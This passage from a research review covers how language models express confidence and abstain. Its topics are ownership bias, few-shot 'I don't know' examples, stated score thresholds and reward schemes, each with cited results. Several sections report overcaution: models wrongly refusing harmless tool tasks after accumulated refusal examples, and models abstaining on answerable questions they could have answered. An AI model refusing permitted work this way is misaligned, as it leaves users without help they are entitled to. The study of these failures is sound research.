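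They call the result ownership bias. Across the six open models, confidence in the assistant's version was higher by an average of 15.8 points with P(True), 18.1 with a stated percentage, and 26.8 with a phrase. The difference varied widely between models. With a stated percentage, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 for Qwen3 30B. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 7.6 points for P(True), 11.2 for a stated percentage, and 22.2 for a phrase.

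Exactly one of the four displayed options is right, so a consistent model's confidences in them should add up to 100%. The average totals were higher, which shows overconfidence. Totals for answers shown as the model's own ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on the type of reply, compared with 135% to 243% for answers shown as the user's.

The bias also appeared outside multiple choice, on school maths, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without options, where the average differences ranged from 7.5 to 19.6 points. On school maths, it almost disappeared for Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 27B.

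Chat models have a reputation for agreeing with users, but if that tendency had dominated here, the user's answers would have received more confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence for it. That would be reasonable if the model had chosen the answer, since its choice contains some information, but it is a mistake when a researcher inserted the answer. The two prompts also differ slightly in wording, so the answer's position may not explain the whole effect.

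Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking for its confidence. This needs no extra resources and reduced calibration error in every model on MMLU, by an average of 0.10 with P(True) and 0.26 with phrases. But three of every four displayed answers were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. They didn't measure discrimination separately, and confidence generally looked similar for right and wrong answers. In one encouraging exception, a group of wrong answers got almost no confidence when they came from the user, but up to 60% when they appeared as the model's own.

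Seeing its own answer also makes a model less likely to change it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They then gave it advice from a fictitious second model and let it answer again. The model changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when they replaced that answer with "xx". When the first answer was visible but the adviser's was blanked out, the model never changed its answer. The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the displayed first answer to a different model.

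The same models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much weight it deserves. Suppose a model is 80% confident in one of two options, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other. The model's confidence should become

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63$$

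so it should be less sure but keep its answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that the models lowered their confidence by more than the rule allows after disagreement, and reacted much less strongly to agreement.

Both tendencies may be at work when a user asks "Are you sure?". Having the answer in its own turn pushes the model to keep it, but the question can read as a challenge, which pushes the model to give it up. The question contains no evidence about the answer, so whether the model changes its answer may have little to do with whether it was right. In experiments by Cohen and colleagues, asking this question exposed few false claims.

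## Showing the model examples of "I don't know"

A prompt can include a few sample questions before the real one, some followed by answers and some by "I don't know", instead of asking the model to assess itself. Researchers call this in-context learning or few-shot prompting. It doesn't change the model's weights, but the model predicts each token from all the text before it, so the examples make "I don't know" a more likely reply to the next question. This helps only if the model gives that reply mainly to questions it would otherwise get wrong.

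### "Yo be real"

An early version of the idea, from 2020, was partly a joke. Kevin Lacker found that GPT-3 answered simple factual questions well but answered absurd ones just as readily. When he asked how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, it answered two. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI then put a short introduction above the questions, describing a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense. He also added two nonsense questions as examples. He explained that GPT-3 only completes the text with what such an AI would probably say, whether or not that is correct.

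*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* (Sabeti, 2020) tested a longer version with 13 examples, eight of them sensible questions with answers and five of them nonsense questions answered with "yo be real". Each new question came after the examples, and GPT-3 always output the most likely next token.

| Type of question | Handled as intended |
|---|---|
| Common facts | 10 of 10 accepted |
| Less common or more complicated questions | 8 of 10 accepted |
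| Questions about physically impossible things | 6 of 6 accepted |
| Sensible questions with unknowable answers | 5 of 10 accepted |
| Nonsense | 14 of 15 rejected |

GPT-3 accepted 24 of the 26 sensible questions that have a knowable answer or at least invite an opinion. The only nonsense question it failed to reject was how to calculate the volume of a square. It still gave wrong answers to some of the questions it accepted, including four of the six about impossible things, and replied that a person can walk to Mars.

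The unknowable questions showed that the prompt gave GPT-3 no way to answer "I don't know". GPT-3 replied "yo be real" when asked for Larry Page's Gmail password, and named the New York Yankees as winners of the 2055 World Series. Neither reply is right, because both questions make sense and GPT-3 could not have had the answer to either.

GPT-3 mistakenly rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?" because only two of the example questions began with "How", and both were nonsense. It gave "yo" about twice the probability of the next most likely token. It did have an answer, because when Sabeti typed the first word of an ordinary reply, it went on to explain magnetic storage. After Sabeti added two sensible "How" questions, about changing a tire and how a radio works, GPT-3 answered the hard drive question, and "yo" was no longer among its ten most likely tokens. The total of 24 includes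 this question as accepted, so the original prompt would have scored 23.

Other examples had similar side effects. One nonsense example asked where rocks learn to play piano, and GPT-3 then rejected "Where do people learn to play piano?" It also rejected three sensible questions about rainbows in Hawaii. But it correctly gave the square root of 16, even though an example had asked for the square root of banana. It seems to have partly learned to recognize nonsense questions, but also to treat certain words as signs of nonsense.

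In June 2022, Davis (2022) tested his suspicion that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, whether or not they made sense. His prompt included one example of each of three allowed replies: an answer, "I don't know" for a meaningful question GPT-3 could not answer, and "yo be real" for nonsense. Of about 25 questions, GPT-3 dismissed three meaningful ones as nonsense, including whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand. It replied "I don't know" to several that people would find easy, such as whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. It answered seven, five correctly. Davis judged GPT-3 better than chance but unreliable, and warned that his sample was very small.

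A question that is easy for a person may still be too hard for the model. Davis also asked GPT-3 some of his questions using a prompt that had no examples and did not mention "I don't know". GPT-3 then gave wrong answers to the questions it had declined before, so its "I don't know" replies to those questions were accurate, even though they looked silly.

### Building examples from the model's own mistakes

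Hand-picked examples reflect a person's idea of what is hard. Cohen, Geva and colleagues (2023), in *Crawling the Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models*, let the model's mistakes decide instead. They wanted to extract a network of facts from GPT-3, starting from a subject such as Alan Turing and asking for his birthplace, education and so on. Wrong facts would spoil the network, so they needed GPT-3 to reply "Don't know" where it was likely to err. The construction has five steps:

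1. Collect questions with recorded answers. Theirs came from Wikidata, a public database of facts.
2. Put the questions to the model with a prompt that does not offer "Don't know".
3. Compare its answers with the record.
4. Keep some questions it got right, with their answers. Add some it got wrong, with "Don't know" in place of the answer.
5. Place all these examples before each new question and let the model supply the missing reply.

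If $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer to question $x_i$ and $a_i$ is the recorded one, the example shows

$$z_i = \begin{cases} a_i & \text{if } f(x_i) = a_i \\ \text{"Don't know"} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Cohen, Geva and colleagues used ten examples, five with answers and five with "Don't know". The label depends on whether the model answered the question correctly, regardless of how famous the subject is. For example, if the model named the basketball player Klay Thompson as Bill Clinton's child, the question about Clinton's children would go into the prompt with "Don't know".

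The labels have to come from the model that will see the examples, because models differ in what they know. If they come from a weaker model, some questions marked "Don't know" will be ones the new model can answer, which encourages it to withhold answers it knows. Examples from a stronger model encourage guessing, because they include answers the new model could only guess. The labels can also go out of date when developers fine-tune the model on new facts.

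Even correctly labeled examples can fit more than one rule. Ten examples may fit "decline when you would be wrong", but also "decline questions about birthplaces" or "decline questions about obscure people", and a model can follow the last two without using any information about its own knowledge. Varied examples rule out some of these alternatives, as Sabeti's extra "How" questions did.

A wrong answer is also an imperfect sign of ignorance. The model might have got the same question right on another attempt, or it might have learned a falsehood from its training data and repeat it every time. Cohen, Geva and colleagues deliberately treat both cases as "Don't know", because they care about correct output whatever the cause of the error. But if the model has learned a falsehood, the example marks a question as unknown even though the model has a firm answer to it.

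### Three prompts on the same questions

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), by a second team with the same lead author, compared such examples with two simpler prompts. Models made factual claims in reply to 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. One simpler prompt followed the claim with "Are you sure regarding the correctness of your claim?" and asked for yes or no. The other added a sentence to the original question telling the model to reply only "I don't know" if it was not sure. The third prompt put examples before the question, some marked "Don't know" because the model had failed on them.

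The table gives results for a 2022 version of GPT-3 that is now obsolete. Precision and recall here measure how well each prompt gets the model to reject wrong claims, and an "I don't know" counts as a rejection.

| Dataset | Share of claims wrong | "Are you sure?": precision / recall | "I don't know" instruction: precision / recall | Examples: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 20.2% | 74.8% / 17.9% | 43.0% / 42.1% | 71.5% / 46.3% |
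| TriviaQA | 25.8% | 80.3% / 19.8% | 47.9% / 45.7% | 70.6% / 49.7% |
| Natural Questions | 49.9% | 74.9% / 20.7% | 60.9% / 45.3% | 70.0% / 57.6% |
| PopQA | 56.1% | 74.6% / 22.7% | 52.1% / 37.6% | 76.9% / 37.7% |

Asking "Are you sure?" missed about four in five wrong claims. The instruction caught more of them but also rejected many correct ones. On PopQA, 52.1% of the claims it rejected were wrong, so rejecting claims at random would have been right slightly more often. The examples caught at least as many wrong claims as the instruction on every dataset, and a far higher share of the claims they rejected were wrong.

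These figures can be converted to the average used earlier, $S_{\text{aware}}$. If a share $w$ of all claims is wrong, then with precision $P$ and recall $R$, the share of right claims that the model rejects is

$$\frac{w\,R\,(1-P)}{(1-w)\,P}$$

One minus this figure is the share of correct claims the method keeps, and $S_{\text{aware}}$ is the average of that share and recall. The examples score between 62 and 71 on the four datasets, the instruction between 47 and 64, and "Are you sure?" between 56 and 59. A cut-off on token probability scores between 56 and 76, and beats the examples only on LAMA. This comparison is somewhat unfair to token probability, because Cohen, Hamri and colleagues chose the cut-off to maximise F1, which favours rejecting too many claims.

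The examples had an advantage over the two simpler prompts because they used questions with known answers. But they may have been weaker than they could have been, because the answered examples used the dataset's correct answers and, unlike in the five-step construction, the paper does not mention checking that the model could produce them. If the researchers picked these examples at random from PopQA, more than half would have shown GPT-3 a confident answer to a question it gets wrong. That might be one reason the examples caught only 37.7% of the wrong claims on PopQA.

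The method did not work on every model. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues report no results with examples for ChatGPT because it often failed to understand the task. On LLaMA-7B, a small base model, the method caught about half of the wrong claims, but its precision on Natural Questions was 66.2%, exactly the share of claims that were wrong, so it did no better than random rejection. On PopQA, its precision was 66.8%, although 75.1% of the claims were wrong. The cut-off on token probability did worse than random on both datasets. These odd results suggest that the precision figures and the shares of wrong claims may not cover the same claims.

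The researchers' own method did much better than any of these prompts but needs more model calls. An examiner model generates questions for the model that made the claim, checks the answers for contradictions and then gives a verdict. When the researchers used GPT-3 in both roles and took the majority verdict of three examinations, $S_{\text{aware}}$ was between 76 and 87.

### The share and order of the examples

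Examples in a prompt can also bias the model towards one reply, whatever the question. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found in *Calibrate Before Use* that the choice of examples, their order and the prompt's format could each move GPT-3's accuracy on a task from near chance to near the best results then known. They traced this to a bias towards certain answers, such as those near the end of the prompt or common in the training data. A list of examples that ends with three "I don't know" answers may therefore produce more such replies than the same list in another order.

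Zhao and colleagues estimate the bias by giving the model an input without content, such as "N/A", in place of the final question. They then adjust the probabilities so that this input makes all answers equally likely. With two possible replies, it is enough to divide each reply's probability by its probability for "N/A" and rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives "Don't know" a probability of 80% for "N/A" and 70% for a real question. The corrected figure for the real question is

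$$\frac{0.7/0.8}{0.7/0.8 + 0.3/0.2} \approx 37\%$$

so the model should answer it. The correction improved average accuracy on their tasks by up to 30 points. It suits abstention less well, because "N/A" is not a question anyone can answer. "Don't know" is a sensible reply to it, and the correction would treat that good reply as a bias. Real questions that the model has already answered correctly or incorrectly would make a better reference.

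*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of changing the share of unknown examples. It uses four prompts with ten examples each, of which about 0, 1, 4 and 6 have the reply "UNANSWERED". The labels did not depend on what the tested model knew. For example, when the question is what year Baleka Mbete became deputy president of South Africa, the reply is 2008 in a prompt that demands answers and "UNANSWERED" in the prompt meant to produce the most refusals.

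To separate the number of refusals from their quality, Pan and colleagues defined a Refusal Index. Let $r_i$ be the probability that the model refuses question $i$, and $w_i$ the probability that it would get the question wrong. The index is the correlation between the two rankings:

$$\text{RI} = \text{Corr}\big(\text{Rank}(r_i),\, \text{Rank}(w_i)\big)$$

The correlation is 1 if the model always refuses more readily where it is more likely to be wrong, and 0 if refusals and errors are unrelated. To estimate it, the researchers first let the model refuse, then ask the refused questions again with a prompt that demands an answer. They use a statistical model to infer the correlation from how many questions the chat model got right and wrong, both among those it first refused and among those it answered the first time.

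They compared the four prompts on five open models, using SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. On average, the gap between a model's highest and lowest refusal rates was about as large as its mean rate. The index moved much less, by about 18% of its mean, rising in three models and falling in two. Gemma 3 12B was an exception, with a change of 42%. When models refused more questions, their remaining answers were right more often, which can happen when the signal behind the refusals is moderately informative. But the extra "UNANSWERED" examples mostly made the models more cautious without making them better at choosing what to refuse.

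The wording of the instruction changed along with the examples, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the examples alone. But the wording did not become steadily stricter. The prompt without unanswered examples told the model to answer only if confident, while the one with four such examples told it to make reasonable guesses from partial information. This suggests that the examples caused much of the difference.

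Of the 16 models in the study, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest index on SimpleQA, at 0.52, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.28. Refusal rates varied far more, from 6% for GPT-4.1 to 93% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, so a refusal can mean quite different things from different models.

### Examples compared with instructions and training

Recent models seem to have less trouble understanding such examples than ChatGPT did in 2023. But the 2026 tests mostly use requests that no model could properly fulfil, so they provide little evidence about facts that one particular model lacks.

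In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave models a photograph and an instruction that a robot should not carry out as given, such as handing over a rubber duck when there is none in the scene. They compared giving the models a written policy on when to abstain with giving them a set of examples that included one abstention for each of eight types of faulty instruction.

| Prompt | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6: abstained | GPT-5.4 Mini: abstained |
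|---|---|---|
| Default | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| Written policy | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| Examples | 90.5% | 76.0% |
| Both | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The policy did as well as the examples on the Gemini model and better on the GPT model, and adding examples to the policy raised the score by at most three points. But the models should have abstained on all 1,000 instructions in this test, so a model that always abstained would have scored 100%. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether either method also stopped the models from carrying out reasonable instructions.

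*Abstain-R1* includes answerable questions, which makes its comparison more informative. Its unanswerable questions lack necessary information or rest on a false premise. The researchers put five examples in the prompt, four answerable and one unanswerable. One unanswerable example was enough to make the model abstain, and this mix gave the best balance in a pilot study.

| Model and method | Answerable: answered correctly | Answerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: declined |
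|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, default prompt | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, examples | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, fine-tuning | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, default prompt | 62.4% | 12.7% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, examples | 58.8% | 12.5% | 45.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, default prompt | 71.9% | 11.5% | 56.9% |
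| Qwen2.5 32B, examples | 70.8% | 15.0% | 66.2% |

The smallest model gained the most. With the default prompt, it declined answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones, but with five examples it declined unanswerable questions more often. Fine-tuning gave more correct answers and fewer needless refusals, while the examples caught more of the unanswerable questions. The table therefore only partly supports *Abstain-R1*'s presentation of fine-tuning as the stronger and more stable method. The average of two percentages, unanswerable questions declined and answerable questions not declined, is 68 for the examples and 67 for fine-tuning. Adding reinforcement learning raises it to 74.

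The examples hardly changed which questions the 7B model declined, but it explained why it was declining far more often. The prompt's unanswerable example included an explanation of what information was missing. With the examples, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model both abstained and correctly explained the problem rose from 2.3% to 36.7%.

### When refusals pile up

If a few examples of refusal make a model more cautious, many could make it refuse requests it should fulfil. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, tested this with safety refusals. They filled the conversation history with up to 20 harmful requests, such as moving money to a suspicious account, each followed by a short refusal. Then they gave the model a harmless task that required tools. The table shows how often it wrongly refused.

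| Model | No examples | 1 example | 5 examples | 10 examples | 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 0.9% | 9.2% | 12.7% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.6% | 1.1% | 9.2% | 9.4% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.0% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.6% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 4 4B | 15.7% | 18.1% | 20.4% | 19.8% | 20.8% |
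| Gemma 4 26B | 0.8% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.8% |

Wrongful refusals increased in every model, but by very different amounts. One example increased them only slightly, and in both Llama models most of the increase came within the first five examples. After 20 examples, all of them refusals, every model still accepted at least 79% of the ordinary tasks.

These refusals concern danger rather than ignorance, which probably matters. A request to move money to a suspicious account looks different from a request to check a balance, so a model can limit its refusals to dangerous requests, but an unknown trivia question looks much like a known one. A run of 20 "I don't know" replies might therefore spread to known questions more easily than these refusals spread to harmless tasks, though this experiment does not test that.

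Sun and colleagues found that adding refusal examples did not reliably make models refuse more harmful requests. On their own set of harmful requests, all seven models behaved safely in at least 90% of cases after 20 examples. On another set, AgentHarm, Qwen3 30B's rate of safe behaviour fell from 63% to 22%, although it refused the fewest ordinary tasks of any model. The examples also made models worse at using tools. Llama 3.1 8B lost 20 points on one test of calling the right tool with the right inputs.

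## Telling the model when to abstain

Examples of "I don't know" leave the model to infer when to use that reply, but an instruction can tell it when to abstain. The simplest instruction allows the model to say so if it doesn't know the answer. A second kind sets a confidence threshold, such as answering only when more than 75% sure. A third gives the points for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and the model has to work out when answering has a higher expected score than abstaining.

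Permission to say "I don't know" doesn't define "know", so each model can apply its own standard. Giving the model a confidence threshold or a points system allows a stricter test, because a model that follows it should answer fewer questions when the threshold or the penalty for an error goes up.

### The threshold rule

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed stating a threshold and its points in the prompt of ordinary test questions. For a threshold $t$, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, its expected score for answering is

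$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

Abstaining scores 0, so answering gives a higher expected score only when $p$ is greater than $t$. Here $t$ equals the cut-off $L/(G+L)$ from the section on forecasts, with a gain $G$ of 1.

At $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. Answering has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points for a model with an 80% chance of being right, and 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points for one with a 70% chance. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which must be a mistake, because its formula gives 3 and a penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile from a 67% chance of being right.

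In the results below, a model that answers a share $c$ of the questions and gets a share $a$ of those right has an average score of $c\,(a-t)/(1-t)$. A score below zero therefore means that its answers were right less often than the threshold $t$ requires, and that it would have scored higher by never answering.

The proposal responds to the way most tests score models. Of ten popular benchmarks the team examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", so even a wild guess has a better expected score than abstaining. A hidden penalty for errors would only partly fix this, because the size of the penalty would determine whether a model that guesses often or one that abstains often scores higher. If the prompt states the penalty, the same model can guess more or less often to suit it. Some exams for people already state a penalty for wrong answers, including India's JEE entrance exam and older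 versions of the American SAT.

The results of GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, show how much the scoring matters. According to the website Live in the Future, it had the highest accuracy yet on the knowledge benchmark AA-Omniscience, at 57%. But it gave a wrong answer to nearly nine in ten of the questions it didn't get right, so it abstained on only about 5% of all questions. If each error lost 3 points, the same replies would average below −0.5 points per question.

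### Permission and its side effects

Permission to abstain can have large effects on its own. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told three models to say "I don't know" when uncertain, then asked them questions from PopQA, many about obscure subjects. After each abstention they required a best guess, which showed whether the model had withheld a right answer or a wrong one.

| Model | Answered without permission | Answered with permission | Errors withheld | Right answers kept | $S_{\text{aware}}$ |
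|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97% | 29% | 87.7% | 46.8% | 67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 99.9% | 70.4% | 47.0% | 83.6% | 65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.3% | 0.2% | 100% | 0.6% | 50 |

GPT-5 mini and Gemini were about equally good at choosing what to withhold, but GPT-5 mini lost more than half of its right answers. Llama, a small model from 2024, almost stopped answering.

Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a longer instruction describing the situations that call for abstention and put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Models then abstained more often when they should, with little increase in needless abstention. The researchers still doubt that a prompt can fix the underlying problem, because their benchmark results suggest that models reason poorly about uncertainty.

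The benchmark combines 20 datasets, with over 35,000 questions that have no definite answer as posed. Llama models with 405 billion parameters were hardly better at abstaining than those with 8 billion. Two models trained in step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, abstained 24% less on average than the models they were trained from. They abstained less even in maths and science, the subjects such training concentrates on. When Kirichenko and colleagues deleted the information needed to solve a problem, the reasoning models often made it up.

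Raising s1.1's thinking budget from 512 up to 4,096 tokens made it more accurate on answerable problems, while its abstention stayed the same or fell. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The written reasoning often included doubts that the final answer left out, so the models seem to have detected some sign of a problem but answered anyway. One possible cause is reinforcement learning that rewards only checkable answers. In Tülu 3, an open model whose makers published every stage of its post-training, abstention fell at the reinforcement learning stage.

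The 24% figure rests on two models from early 2025 and may not apply to facts that one model happens to lack.

### Do models follow the number?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) later tested their proposal on four leading models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They used an equivalent scale on which a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention $t$, so an abstention scores 0.75 at a threshold of 75%. Subtracting $t$ from each score and dividing by $1-t$ gives the earlier scale.

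Each model received all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without the rule. The table shows results at a threshold of 50%, where the net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. For the last column, the model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent.

| Model | Right, no rule | Net score, no rule | Net score, rule stated | Rule and consistency check |
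|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule improved every model's net score, and all four abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero. When they were told to answer only if they were more than 75% likely to be right, they were right on fewer than 75% of the questions they answered. This could be due more to overconfidence than to failure to follow the rule. A model that estimates its chance of being right at 80% when it is really 60% can follow the rule and still lose points.

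Researchers can separate those two failures by comparing each decision with the model's own stated confidence. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* with a test called RiskEval. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and an error lost between 0.1 and 100 points, which corresponds to confidence thresholds for answering of 9% to 99%. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions) and school maths.

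Abstention rates and stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty for a wrong answer. The next table shows four of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more, where answering improves the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 91%. The scores are scaled to the size of the penalty. For the last column, the researchers ignored the model's own decision and counted it as answering only when its stated confidence was above the threshold.

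| Model | Mean stated confidence | Decisions that fit it | Score, own decisions | Score, threshold applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3 Next, thinking | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

GPT-5 nano typically stated a confidence of around 50% and answered anyway, even though such low confidence was a reason to abstain. Adding an instruction to use the stated confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

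Applying the threshold afterwards improved all ten models' scores, but none rose above zero, so never answering would still have been better. The models' stated confidence was too high for such a strict rule. This also explains why Qwen3 Next appears more consistent than GPT-5 nano. Qwen3 Next stated very high confidence so often that it frequently met the threshold for answering, even though its answers were mostly wrong.

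### Rewards for abstaining

RiskEval varied only the loss for an error. Zong and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If a right answer earns $\alpha$, a wrong one costs $\beta$ and an abstention earns $\gamma$, answering pays when

$$p > \frac{\beta + \gamma}{\alpha + \beta}$$

They tried extreme values on GPT-5 mini, again with PopQA. The thresholds below follow from the formula, and the shares of questions answered follow from the paper's other figures.

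| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Answering pays above | Questions answered | Errors withheld | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 69% | 48.1% | 90.0% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 75% | 40.0% | 94.2% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 69% | 47.4% | 90.6% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | never | 43% | 77.6% | 67.7% |

Making the penalty for errors a hundred times larger changed nothing, while a large reward for abstaining had a strong effect. Rewards are therefore more useful than penalties, at least for this model. But the model wasn't choosing by expected score, because it still answered 43% of the questions when abstaining earned 40 points and answering earned at most 1.

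The full I-CALM prompt combines modest payoffs (+1, −1 and +0.4) with a request for stated confidence and five general principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. It gave $S_{\text{aware}}$ scores of 72 for GPT-5 mini, 69 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 75 for Llama 3 8B, better than permission alone for all three. Without the request for stated confidence, GPT-5 mini abstained too much, answering 25% of the questions instead of 56%. Withholding the answers with the lowest stated confidence, at the same overall rate, scored 74, 66 and 64, so the full prompt was better for Gemini and Llama but slightly worse for GPT-5 mini.

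### The word "abstain" and the threshold

An instruction about when to abstain also tells the model that abstaining is allowed. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the two effects in open models. The main set was 12 versions of four small models (three to eight billion parameters), taken from successive stages of post-training. One prompt stated the rule in Kalai and colleagues' wording, and another added a line telling the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". The table shows the share of 500 trivia questions on which models abstained.

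| Model | Rule only: none / 50% / 75% / 90% | With "I abstain" line: none / 50% / 75% / 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 12 versions | 4 / 24 / 20 / 19 | 54 / 93 / 91 / 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B, final version | 12 / 80 / 70 / 68 | 58 / 97 / 97 / 98 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 / 19 / 17 / 19 | 42 / 63 / 66 / 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6 / 17 / 16 / 14 | 18 / 38 / 40 / 41 |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered average abstention by 0.8 points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. A rate of 93% has little room to rise, but the rates for Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 had plenty of room and also barely changed.

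Results with other wordings confirm that the threshold number had little effect. With the threshold fixed at 75%, the 12 versions abstained on 24% of questions when the prompt included a scoring rule that deducted 3 points for an error, and on 10% when it gave only the threshold. They abstained on 55% when the prompt simply allowed them to abstain and gave no threshold.

Moon also checked individual questions. If a model's confidence in an answer stays the same, it can't sensibly decline a question at a low threshold and then answer it at a higher one. On average, models broke this rule on 13.5% of questions, and one version broke it on 40%. Some of these reversals may not be mistakes, because the threshold itself might have changed the model's confidence.

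Poor self-knowledge can't be the only reason these models fail to follow the rule, because on average they barely followed it even when told their chances of being right. Moon showed each model its own answer, the probability that the answer was correct, and the threshold, then asked whether it would give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 0.31 on a smaller version of the test, but this ability did not carry over to their decisions about ordinary questions.

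### Evidence that confidence affects the decision

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, March 2026), whose lead researcher also led the earlier experiments on conflicting advice, contrasts with these results. The researchers turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple choice with four options. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model.

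The models first had to choose one of the four options. The researchers recorded the token probability of the choice, adjusted it to match accuracy, and separately asked for a confidence phrase. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining and a warning that some might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence from the first round was a much better predictor of which questions it declined than their general difficulty or wording. Stated confidence improved the prediction in all four models, even though it was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones.

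To test whether confidence affects abstention rather than just predicting it, the researchers altered Gemma's internal activity. They took the difference between its activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that pattern while it processed new ones. Gemma's abstention rate was 28.2% without intervention, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. However, the researchers had defined high confidence as a large gap between the best answer and the abstention option. The pattern may therefore partly represent a tendency to abstain or answer, which would produce some of this effect without any change in confidence.

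The final experiment resembles the tests of stated thresholds. The prompt told the model to estimate privately its chance of being right, to answer if this exceeded $T$%, and otherwise to reply "5", meaning that it wished to ask an all-knowing model for advice. $T$ ran from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. GPT-4o did ask for help more often as $T$ rose. For a confidence of $c$%, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or ask was roughly

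$$T_{50} = 1.80\,c - 97.6$$

A model that followed the instruction would have $T_{50} = c$. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o asked for help half the time when the threshold was only 46%, and at 60% confidence it did so when the threshold was about 10%. It responded to the number but was far more cautious than the prompt required.

The same prompt failed on Gemma, which asked for help less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, and only 34.4% of the time above that. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases. At a threshold of 100%, Gemma asked for help on more than 80% of questions with 13 of the paraphrases, and the researchers used the one with which it asked on every question. They also left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it had abstained on only 4% of questions in the second round. The findings therefore come from models and wordings that produced enough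 abstention to study.

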